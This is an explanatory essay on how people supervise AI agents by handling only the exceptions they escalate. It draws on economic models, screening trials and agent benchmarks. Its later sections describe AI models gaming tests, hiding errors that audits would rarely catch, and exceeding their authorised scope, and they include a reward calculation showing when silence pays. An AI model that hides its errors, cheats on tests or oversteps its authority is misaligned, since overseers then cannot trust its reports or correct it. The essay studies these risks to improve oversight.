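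Running time gives a better idea of the load. On 11 June, the median OpenAI employee's agents ran for a total of two and a half hours. If agents asked a question every two hours and each answer took six minutes, that employee would get about one question a day. Employees at the 99th percentile, whose agents had recently averaged about 71 hours of running time a day, would get about 35 questions and spend three and a half hours answering them. By this measure, only the heaviest users come near a full day of answering questions.

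Anthropic's figures are higher. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, combined the company's internal records with surveys and 17 interviews. By August 2026, agents directed by employees worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports a ratio of 19 to one in the research departments.

If each agent asks a question every two hours and each answer takes six minutes, answering 19 agents would take up 95% of a person's time. The average wait for an answer to begin would be nearly two hours if agents kept asking while they waited. Researchers presumably have other work to do, so their agents must ask less often, the answers must take less time, or many questions must go unanswered for a long time.

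Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. Questions every two hours can't explain this, since one person would need about 100 agents before each was idle 80% of the time. It's more likely that agents ask far more often, or that people are away from the queue, in meetings or busy with other work. If agents asked after every six minutes of work, five per person would be enough to produce the same wait. The 80% probably also includes agents that had finished and were waiting for somebody to look at the result, so it doesn't measure exceptions alone.

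Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention now limits what agents can produce. One employee described "an army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention". Another, quoted in Infobae's *Anthropic redujo a la mitad la contratación de empleados jóvenes* (2026), compared the job to minding several children whose worries all demand equal attention. In an April survey, 20% of employees said their work had changed from doing tasks to managing Claudes.

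Employees have responded by building tools to sort the requests and see what their agents are doing. Wilmers and colleagues call this "meta-work", and its share of employees' interactive sessions with Claude rose from 10% to 22%. By Simon's test, such a tool is worth having only if it saves more attention than it takes. Anthropic is an unusual company, and Wilmers and colleagues caution that much of the economy could not copy its practices.

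Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. An agent that costs almost nothing to run can wait all afternoon if its report is due on Friday, so one person could answer for 18 such agents and let each question wait for an hour. But Waymo's cars were blocking a junction while they waited, and for work like that a company has to staff for its worst hour.

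## How well has sending only the hard cases to people worked so far?

Law firms that send only the hard questions to partners bring in more revenue per lawyer, and a large Swedish trial of breast screening found more cancers with far fewer readings by radiologists. The evidence on AI agents is weaker because researchers have counted how often people approve, interrupt and answer their agents, but not how many of the agents' mistakes they missed.

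### Law firms

In a law firm, associates do the more routine work and take the questions they can't answer to a partner. *The Returns to Knowledge Hierarchies* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2016) estimated what this arrangement is worth, using data on law offices' revenue, payroll and numbers of partners and associates from the 1992 US Census of Services. Its main sample had 9,283 offices.

Nobody can observe what the same lawyers would have earned without a hierarchy, so Garicano and Hubbard worked it out in three steps:

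1. They assumed that a partner keeps hiring associates until one more would cost as much as it brings in. The cost of the last associate, compared with average revenue per lawyer, then shows how much working time the team loses by having to consult one another.
2. For a general practice, the estimate implies that a partner's first associate adds 64% of a lawyer's working time to the team. Together, the two lose at most 18% of their time to coordination.
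3. They then calculated each office's revenue if every lawyer took a representative share of its problems and nobody consulted anybody.

Revenue per lawyer averaged $227,000 with the hierarchy and would have been at most $175,000 without it, so the hierarchy raised output by at least 30%. The gain was 26% at the median office and 58% at the 90th percentile. If consulting had taken no time, revenue per lawyer would have been about $280,000, so the offices achieved about half the possible gain.

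The time lost to consulting, which corresponds to the helping cost in Garicano's model, varied a lot between fields. By the same calculation, a first associate adds the equivalent of about 83% of a lawyer's time in an office that does only corporate law, but about 41% in one that represents only plaintiffs in negligence cases. In offices that serve individuals and do no litigation, the hierarchy made little difference to lawyers' earnings.

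No office in the data switched from one arrangement to the other, so the estimated 30% gain depends on the model. Garicano and Hubbard's estimate is too low because they understate what an extra associate costs, but even a tenfold increase in one uncertain part of that cost raised the gain only to 40%. Client behavior could bias the estimate in the other direction, since without hierarchies clients would presumably take simple problems to less skilled lawyers, which would recover some of the loss. Revenue is also a poor measure of mistakes, because an associate who gives a wrong answer without asking a partner can still bill the client for it.

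*Hierarchies, Specialization, and the Utilization of Knowledge* (Garicano and Hubbard, 2004) found that more lawyers work in hierarchies, with more associates per partner, where markets are larger and lawyers specialise more by field. This fits the idea that expertise is worthwhile when an expert has enough questions to answer.

### French manufacturers

Garicano's model also predicts that, if wages reflect knowledge, average pay in a firm's existing layers will fall when the firm grows by adding a layer at the top. The new manager takes over the rarest problems, so everyone below can know less.

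Caliendo, Monte and Rossi-Hansberg (2015), in *The Anatomy of French Production Hierarchies*, tested this on French manufacturers between 2002 and 2007, using data covering about 90% of the sector's value added. They sorted employees into up to four layers by occupation: clerks and blue-collar workers, supervisors, senior staff, and owners or directors. Average wages fell in every existing layer at firms that grew by adding a layer, and rose in every layer at firms that grew without adding one.

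The firms did not cut anyone's pay to do this. They changed who worked in each layer, mainly by hiring people with less experience.

The table shows average hourly wages in euros for typical firms, as reproduced in Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey.

| Layers in the firm | Bottom layer | Second layer | Third layer | Fourth layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.15 | 30.89 | – | – |
| 3 | 16.91 | 25.81 | 57.43 | – |
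| 4 | 16.90 | 24.79 | 43.60 | 87.66 |

Pay in the bottom layer hardly differs between firms with three layers and firms with four. The largest gap is in the third layer, whose members run a three-layer firm but have a boss in a four-layer one. The table compares different firms, but Caliendo and colleagues found the same pattern when they followed individual firms over time.

The researchers do not claim that adding a layer caused the change in pay. Firms that added layers also tended to grow more, and a fast-growing firm may hire many inexperienced people for other reasons. The pyramid shape is not universal either, since only 57% of the firms with four layers had at least as many working hours in each layer as in the one above.

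Two studies of information technology come closer to the case of AI. Nicholas Bloom, Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen studied about 1,000 firms to test the model's prediction that easier access to knowledge and easier communication have opposite effects. Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg report that the prediction held, though this is also an association and their survey doesn't give its size. Firms with computer networks moved decisions up, from workers to plant managers and from plant managers to headquarters. Firms with planning software or computer-aided design moved decisions down. Daniel Paravisini and Antoinette Schoar studied a Colombian bank that introduced computer-based credit scores. Its managers then spent more of their time on the hardest lending decisions.

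### When AI sorts the cases

The strongest evidence comes from MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a trial of more than 100,000 women in Sweden that used an AI system much like the credit score. Kristina Lång of Lund University and her colleagues randomly assigned each woman to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to AI-supported screening. In the AI-supported group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the AI also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

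| Result | Two radiologists for every mammogram | AI decides whether one or two read it |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 109,692 | 61,248 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The AI arrangement reduced readings by 44% and found more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings are the best check on the arrangement, because they include those the radiologists missed. The trial aimed to show that the AI arrangement was no worse on this measure, and it succeeded. The AI group had a slightly lower rate of these cancers, but the difference could be due to chance.

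At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the AI never settled a case alone and the arrangement could have saved at most half of the readings. It came close to that limit. The same kind of limit applies when a person has to check every case an agent settles. The trial also didn't test sorting the mammograms separately from marking suspicious areas, so the extra cancers detected may be due more to the marks. It used a single AI system in one country's screening programme, and other systems may sort less well.

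Economists have tested arrangements in which the AI settles some cases. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues report an experiment with professional radiologists who read chest X-rays. The experiment varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's predictions and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved the radiologists' judgements. The AI's predictions did not improve them on average, although the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists.

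The average combines two opposite effects, because the predictions helped when the AI was confident and did harm when it was unsure. The radiologists also gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated its prediction as separate evidence even when both relied on the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually give a case to either the AI or a radiologist alone, rather than to a radiologist with AI help.

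Agarwal, Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky reached a similar conclusion about fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). In their online experiment, people judging whether statements were true relied too little on the AI's predictions, mainly because they overrated their own judgement, and made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy let the AI decide the statements it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its predictions. Nearly all the benefit came from letting the AI decide those statements, and showing people its predictions added almost nothing.

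An example with invented numbers shows when such a division works. Suppose the AI is confident about 60 of 100 statements. It gets 57 of those 60 right and 24 of the other 40. People get 50 of the same 60 right and 30 of the same 40.

| Who decides | Right out of the 60 | Right out of the 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 24 | 81 |
| People alone | 50 | 30 | 80 |
| AI decides the 60, people the 40 | 57 | 30 | 87 |

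Dividing the cases beats people alone because the AI does better on the cases it keeps, and it beats the AI alone because people do better on the cases they receive. How well each does overall doesn't matter. If people got only 22 of their 40 cases right, the division would score 79, and the AI would do better alone. The division also depends on how well the AI's confidence predicts which cases it gets right. Even in the favourable version, the AI gets three of its 60 cases wrong, and nobody checks them.

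All these systems classify cases. An X-ray arrives complete and needs one judgement from a short list of answers, and the AI can score it before anyone starts work. An agent carries out many steps, and a hard choice may appear only halfway through, when the agent may already have changed files or sent messages. An early mistake may affect everything it does afterwards. The trials therefore show that dividing cases can work when a system scores them well, but they provide little evidence about whether an agent will stop in the right place.

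### How people oversee coding agents

The largest study of agents in use, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), drew on interactive Claude Code sessions and nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but users can choose to approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They stepped in during about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts working until it stops.)

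Anthropic argues that the two increases are related. New users approve each step beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. They have in effect moved from approving every action to a version of management by exception in which the person looks for the exceptions.

The change may also have other causes. Manual approval is the default, so new users may take time to find the setting they prefer. People may also be tired of prompts, since Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes users who stop paying close attention to what they approve. Experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The figures for automatic approval and interruptions cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions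 averaged at least about five a day. Such heavy users probably differed from the others from the start.

Claude Code also stops on its own to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the agent has some sense of its own uncertainty, but cautions that the agent may be asking unnecessary questions or asking at the wrong moments, and that features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

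Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches. Another, which accounted for 21% of stops, was to gather diagnostic information or test results. The people who interrupted it had these reasons:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
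| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The 32% in the first row are probably cases where the agent should have asked or had made a mistake, and the person noticed first. If the same share applies to experienced users, they give the agent something it needed in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how many more turns needed a correction and didn't get one.

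Most of this supervision covers very short stretches of work, with a median turn of about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns grew much longer. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled.

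For agents built by other companies, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Overall, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. Claude also classified these actions and sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none, so the shares with a person involved are upper limits.

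Anthropic studied its own product and had data only from its own models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the conversations to check Claude's classifications. Nearly all the Claude Code sessions involved software, which is easier to check than most work because people can run and test it. Where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it, people may be slower to move from approving steps to watching for problems.

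### What the supervisor needs to know

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines how people and agents divided decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the important decisions in each session and recorded who made them. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it.

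This resembles the division between preference and ability. But answering exceptions is only part of the user's role, because users also make many planning decisions in their opening instructions.

The study also offers some evidence that the supervisor's knowledge matters, as it does in a knowledge hierarchy. Claude rated each user's expertise in the task itself, rather than in programming. An accountant who can't write code but knows exactly which rules a program must enforce counts as an expert.

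| Measure | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
|---|---|---|
| Actions by the agent for each instruction | 5 | 12 (experts) |
| Sessions with verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone above novice) |

Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found firm evidence, such as passing tests. The differences in outcome remained when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar value. Most of the improvement came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a supervisor seems to need a working knowledge of the task but not mastery. Experts also get more work out of each instruction, so supervising takes less of their attention.

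These results are correlations, and the measures of expertise and success overlap because both come from the same transcripts. The expertise rating depends partly on whether the user corrects Claude or Claude corrects the user, so a session that goes smoothly could make the user look more expert. People who are better at describing what they want might also score higher on both measures without knowing more about the subject.

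### The case against relying on the user

The rise in interruptions is reassuring only if users can tell when to interrupt. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, doubt that users usually can. They argue that intervening depends on knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing enough of what it is doing, and having real control over it. In the products they observed, companies put most of their effort into ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and confirmation prompts, and much less into helping people understand what the agent has done.

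Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The laboratory calculates an average for each fly and then averages across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the allowed margin and it passed.

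The researchers found the error only when they went through the agent's steps. The agent had not reported a problem, so nothing entered the queue of exceptions. Taylor's method would have missed the error too, because the result matched the standard. With another set of flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

Reading the steps agents take is slow work. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer this one question, and the 7,230-word log would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

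One scientist in the laboratory used a faster check on a different task, in which the agent had to classify when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. He plotted the positions of the left and right legs over two seconds. A walking fly alternates its legs, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn, and if they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot lets him judge a long table of coordinates at a glance. But it can still look right when every label is off by one video frame, an error the agent can make by confusing programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

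People can also do more of the work in advance by limiting what the agent may do and explaining how to do the task, which Passi and Singh call steering. In a small experiment, the laboratory compared short instructions with detailed ones that included intermediate steps and helper programs. The agent did slightly worse with the short instructions, but the detailed ones cost more to run and took the scientists effort to write. People lose much of the benefit of delegating if they have to spell out every step.

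For these reasons, Passi and Singh want to share responsibility for oversight more widely. They say developers should let users click on part of a result to see the steps that produced it. Companies that use agents should give supervisors time, training and the authority to stop an agent, and keep the records needed to investigate failures. Otherwise, they argue, users will take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

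Their evidence is a handful of cases from a team whose job was to test agents, and the team examined the work only after each run. The cases show that such errors happen, but not how often in everyday use. Anthropic agrees that a person in the approval chain isn't enough and that users need a reliable view of what agents are doing. The disagreement is about how reassuring experienced users' current behavior is. A company could find out by having an expert review the agent's steps in a random sample of turns that nobody interrupted, as the laboratory did with the flies.

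## Will an agent report the exceptions it meets?

An expert who reviews uninterrupted turns is looking for silent errors, which are wrong results that agents deliver as finished. An agent may deliver a wrong result this way because it doesn't know the result is wrong, or because training rewarded it more for finishing than for asking.

### What a quiet queue can hide

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 cases and would get 100 of them wrong. It recognises 70 of the 100 and escalates them, along with 50 cases that it would have got right. The person receives these 120 cases, and the agent delivers the other 880 as finished, of which 30 (3.4%) are wrong. Even if the person handles all 120 correctly, those 30 errors remain.

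The number of questions an agent asks is a poor guide to how many silent errors it makes. The table compares this agent with three others, each handling 1,000 cases.

| Agent | Cases it would get wrong | Of these, cases it escalates | Needless escalations | Questions for the person | Silent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent above | 100 | 70 | 50 | 120 | 30 |
| More capable | 50 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 10 |
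| Less aware of its limits | 100 | 40 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Never asks | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The second and third agents send the same number of questions, but one makes six times as many silent errors as the other. The agent with an empty queue makes the most silent errors. A manager who sees the queue shrink from 120 to 90 therefore can't tell whether the agent has become more capable or worse at noticing its mistakes.

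A random audit can tell them apart, because it doesn't depend on what the agent notices or reports, but it takes a lot of time. If the person checks 5% of the 880 finished cases, or 44 cases, they will find about 1.5 of the 30 errors on average, with roughly a one in five chance of finding none. At 15 minutes a case, the audit takes 11 hours, nearly as long as answering all 120 questions at six minutes each. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, they would have to check about 83 cases.

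A single small audit also gives only a rough estimate of the error rate. Two errors in 44 cases would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 15%. A company would have to combine its audits over many weeks to tell whether a new version of an agent makes fewer silent errors.

### Do agents know how often they are wrong?

The 30 errors in the example would matter less if the agent could detect that it might have made them. Recent agents are poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence does not match how often they are right. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. All the results showed overconfidence, and some agents that succeeded only 22% of the time predicted a 77% success rate.

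*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The model's stated confidence exceeded its success rate on all five sets of tasks and with all three methods of eliciting confidence. The average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

An overconfident agent will sometimes guess when it should ask. In the earlier example, where a question takes five minutes and a mistake loses 60, an agent should ask if its chance of error is above 8.3%. Suppose its guesses are right 70% of the time but it believes they are right 95% of the time. It will guess, and lose 18 minutes on average instead of the five that a question takes.

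If an agent always overstates its chances by the same amount, a company can partly correct for this by adjusting the figure or lowering the threshold for asking. But that helps to pick out the bad cases only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong than when it is right. Kaddour and colleagues found that agents tended to separate successes from failures better before starting a task than when reviewing the finished work, although they had less information beforehand and the difference wasn't always significant. Asking an agent at the end whether it is sure may therefore be of little use. Telling it to look for bugs in the work gave the best calibration.

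Making an agent keep track of its own doubts may also make it slightly less capable. In the experiments with GPT-5.1 and four other models, the average success rate fell from 28.6% with the simplest method of tracking uncertainty to 27.0% with the most elaborate.

### Do agents notice that something is missing?

A person can use an estimate of the chance of success to decide which results to check, but not to find out what the agent needs to know. Other experiments remove information from the instructions and record whether the agent asks for it.

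*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is built from 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks that strong models could usually complete. Annotators planted three to five gaps in each task by removing a fact, making a requirement ambiguous or adding a contradiction. One database task, for example, asks for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, another language model, which supplied the missing information only when asked about a planted gap.

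The researchers kept only tasks that models could almost never pass without asking. A task counted as passed if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Task type and model | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were about a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
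| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The pass rates understate how well agents would do in everyday work, because an agent had to find every gap to pass. An agent with a 61% chance of finding each of four independent gaps will find all four only 14% of the time. The share of gaps that agents asked about is a better guide to their everyday performance. On software tasks, every model missed more than 60% of the gaps.

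Careless reading was only part of the reason the models missed gaps, because most gaps become visible only once work is under way. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions about the database tasks from the written instructions alone, without database access, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. This late discovery is a problem for the common practice of having an agent ask all its questions at the start.

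Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, removed information from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software problems, and split the work between two agents. One fixed the code while the other watched its progress for signs that something was missing. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that could also ask for missing information.

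*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about a later version of the paper, adds that the same model solved 54.8% when it couldn't ask and 70.4% when it had the full instructions. So the pair made up for nearly all of the loss caused by the missing information. It asked questions on 69% of the problems, about three each time, which works out to about 14 questions for every additional problem solved. Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, also solved 69.4% in the paired arrangement but averaged almost nine questions per task.

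The two studies differ partly because they use different tasks. A model that can't ask still solves more than half of the problems in Edwards and Schuster's test, so many of the gaps in those problems are easy to guess or don't matter. Trinh and colleagues avoided SWE-bench Verified because leading models have memorised many of its problems, and memorisation may help an agent fill a gap without noticing it.

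Newer models still often ask about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users with different habits. The users most often left requirements unstated when they wanted information, but only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of those cases. Across all models, only 24% of questions were about something the user had left out, 53% were about a requirement the user had already stated, and the rest were about neither.

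The agents responded more to explicit instructions about when to check in. On tasks that involved taking an action, they asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review the action first and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead.

### When in the task the question comes

An agent that notices a gap late may already have done work that the answer makes useless. In the models of asking described earlier, an answer is equally useful whenever it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of timing without leaving the agent to decide whether to ask. They took 84 tasks with incomplete instructions and supplied the missing information partway through, in a message like one a user might send after forgetting to mention something. The agents were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, with DeepSeek V3.2 on some tasks.

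The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, depending on when the information arrived. "Goal" means the instructions were unclear about what to produce, and "input" means they didn't identify the data to use.

| When the information arrived | Using online tools: goal | Using online tools: input | Repairing code: goal | Repairing code: input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instructions | 80% | 57% | 83% | 83% |
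| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% | 86% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% | 36% | 81% | 92% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% | 67% | 79% |
| 70% | 39% | 32% | 81% | 79% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% | 71% | 75% |
| Never | 40% | 33% | 46% | 63% |

The tasks with online tools took only six to 20 actions, so 10% of the way through means the first or second action. An agent that learned the goal at that point did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. By 70% of the way through, learning the goal was no better than never learning it. The value of receiving missing data fell more gradually.

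Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than no clarification, but the code repair results in the last two columns don't support that. Even at the 90% point, agents that got the information did clearly better than those that didn't. Each column covers only 18 to 28 pairings of a task with a model, and some results are odd, such as agents doing better with late information than with full instructions. The safest reading is that earlier clarification is better, by an amount that depends on the task.

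The researchers then ran 300 sessions on simulated office tasks in which three of the models could decide for themselves when to ask questions. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. None of them asked about goals at the start, when the answer would have been most valuable. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 but completed fewer of its sessions, 3% against 11%. That comparison is weak evidence of how good the questions were, because the tasks were so hard that agents seldom succeeded even with full instructions.

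### Which question is worth asking

Many of the questions in these experiments wasted the person's time. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to choose which questions to ask. Suppose a user tells an agent to call "Alex from work". The address book contains two people called Alex, but only one has a work number, so the agent can tell which one to call. The user then tells it to text Maya, who has a home number and a work number, and the request doesn't specify which to use.

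The method lists the actions the request could mean and gives each a probability. A question's value is how much the answer should raise the probability of the most likely action. For Maya, that probability is 50% before the question and 100% after it, so the question has a value of 0.5. For Alex, it is already 100%, so a question has a value of 0. The method subtracts 0.5 for each earlier question about the same detail, and the agent stops asking when the best remaining question's value is less than a tenth of the most likely action's probability.

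The published version of the paper stresses that this separates what the user wants from what the model predicts. A model may give Maya's home number a high probability only because home numbers are common in its training data. Suri and colleagues found that earlier methods had no principled way to decide which questions to ask.

In tests with simulated users, a GPT-4o agent that could ask questions through a tool made 43% of the necessary calls correctly when requests were ambiguous, and it asked 2.7 questions per task. With the method, it made 60% correctly and asked 1.4 questions. The method also halved the number of questions on fully specified requests, from 2.2 to 1.1, but the remaining questions were all about information the user had already given. Both models tested, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5, are now old.

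The method also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. It gives a value of 0.5 both to asking which of two numbers to text and to asking which of two accounts should receive a large payment, whereas the asking threshold would treat these questions very differently.

An agent sometimes identifies what it needs to ask about and still doesn't ask. *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release* (2026) studied agents that turn an engineer's written brief into a calculation of the best shape for a part. The agents tagged the details they had assumed. Allowing one model to ask questions corrected all six of its remaining misreadings, but it also asked 45 questions about complete briefs. When it could ask only about details it had tagged as assumed, the needless questions stopped, but three correct results were also lost. The agent had tagged its assumptions but not asked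 about them.

### When finishing pays better than asking

Ignorance doesn't explain that agent's silence. It may stay silent because developers train and test agents in ways that reward finishing. Trinh and colleagues point out that most benchmarks give complete instructions and score only the result, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores as well as one that asks. Edwards and Schuster likewise describe current agents as largely optimised to work alone. Neither study measured how much this training affects what agents do.

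Garicano's model leaves incentives out, but two other economic models put them back.

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole, in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A manager may have the right to overrule a subordinate, but if she hasn't looked into the matter herself, she does best to accept his recommendation, which gives him real authority. The more decisions she is responsible for, the smaller the share she can look into and the more real authority her subordinates have.

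Suppose that she looks into a share E of decisions and gets a value of 1 from each of those. She accepts the subordinate's choice on the rest and gets a value of α, which is closer to 1 the more his aims resemble hers. If he always has a recommendation, her average value is

E + (1 − E)α.

For an AI agent, α stands for how closely the behaviour that training rewarded matches what the user wants. If α is 0.95, the value falls only from 0.995 to 0.955 when a supervisor goes from looking into 90% of decisions to looking into 10%. If α is 0.6, it falls from 0.96 to 0.64. A person who approves the requests of 20 agents without time to examine them is like the supervisor who looks into 10%, and how much that matters depends on α.

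Wouter Dessein, in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002), asked whether a manager should let a better-informed subordinate decide, or ask him what he knows and decide herself. Suppose the right budget for a project could be anywhere from 0 to 100, and only the subordinate knows what it is. He always wants 10 more than is right. If the manager lets him decide, every budget is 10 too high.

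If she keeps the decision, he has a reason to exaggerate, and she has a reason to discount what he tells her. He can credibly tell her only whether the right budget is below or above 30, so she sets it at 15 or 65. Her typical error (the root of the average squared error) is then about 18, compared with 10 if she leaves the decision to him. When his bias is 30, nothing he tells her is credible, and she does slightly better by ignoring him and always choosing 50 than by letting him decide.

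The subordinate in Dessein's model deliberately distorts his reports. We need not assume that an AI agent does the same, but the result is still a reason to be cautious about relying on escalation when the agent's aims differ from the user's. If they differ a little, letting the agent act may do less harm than acting on its distorted reports, but if they differ a lot, the user needs another source of information.

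### A condition for hiding an error

A simple calculation shows when training would favour silence. Suppose that an agent gets a reward of 1 for a result that looks successful, 0.3 for asking, and −1 if somebody catches a wrong result. If the agent's result is certainly wrong and the chance of detection is p, delivering it anyway earns

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

on average. This is more than 0.3 as long as p is below 0.35, so hiding the error pays unless somebody catches at least 35% of errors. With a random audit of 5% and no other check, hiding earns 0.9, three times as much as asking. The agent need not reason about any of this. Training strengthens whatever earns more reward.

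Most agents that should ask are only unsure whether their result is wrong. If the chance that it is wrong is e and the chance that people detect an error is p, delivering the result earns the agent 1 − 2pe, and asking is better only when p × e is above 0.35. An agent with a 50% chance of being wrong will therefore ask only if the chance of detection is above 70%. An agent with a 10% chance of being wrong will never ask, even if people catch every error, although 10% is above the 8.3% threshold for asking about a 60-minute mistake.

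| Change to the reward scheme | What is needed to make the agent ask at an 8.3% chance of error |
|---|---|
| Larger penalty, every error caught | −7.4 for a wrong result instead of −1 |
| Larger penalty, 5% of errors caught | −167 |
| Larger reward for asking, every error caught | 0.83 instead of 0.3 |
| Larger reward for asking, 5% of errors caught | 0.99 |

The drawback of the last two rows is that an agent that earns 0.99 for asking and 1 for finishing has little reason to finish anything difficult. The penalties apply only to errors that people catch, so they also reward an agent for making its errors harder to catch. These rewards are invented, and real training is more complicated, but the same incentives would apply to any scheme that rewards results that look right.

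### Agents that exceeded their authority

Some of the evidence from 2026 concerns agents doing things they were not permitted to do. METR, a non-profit that tests the abilities of AI systems, reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on its tests. METR did not consider its estimates of how long a task the model could handle to be robust. OpenAI has said that a model built for long tasks went beyond what it was authorised to do. In September, Reuters carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra publicly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

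An agent that cheats on a test has met an exception, a task it can't complete within the rules, and has delivered a result without reporting it. An agent that goes beyond its scope has acted where it should have asked. These cases fit the calculation above, but they don't prove that rewards were the cause. The agent may have misunderstood its limits rather than disregarded them, which can look the same from outside, and the remedy for a misunderstanding is clearer instructions.

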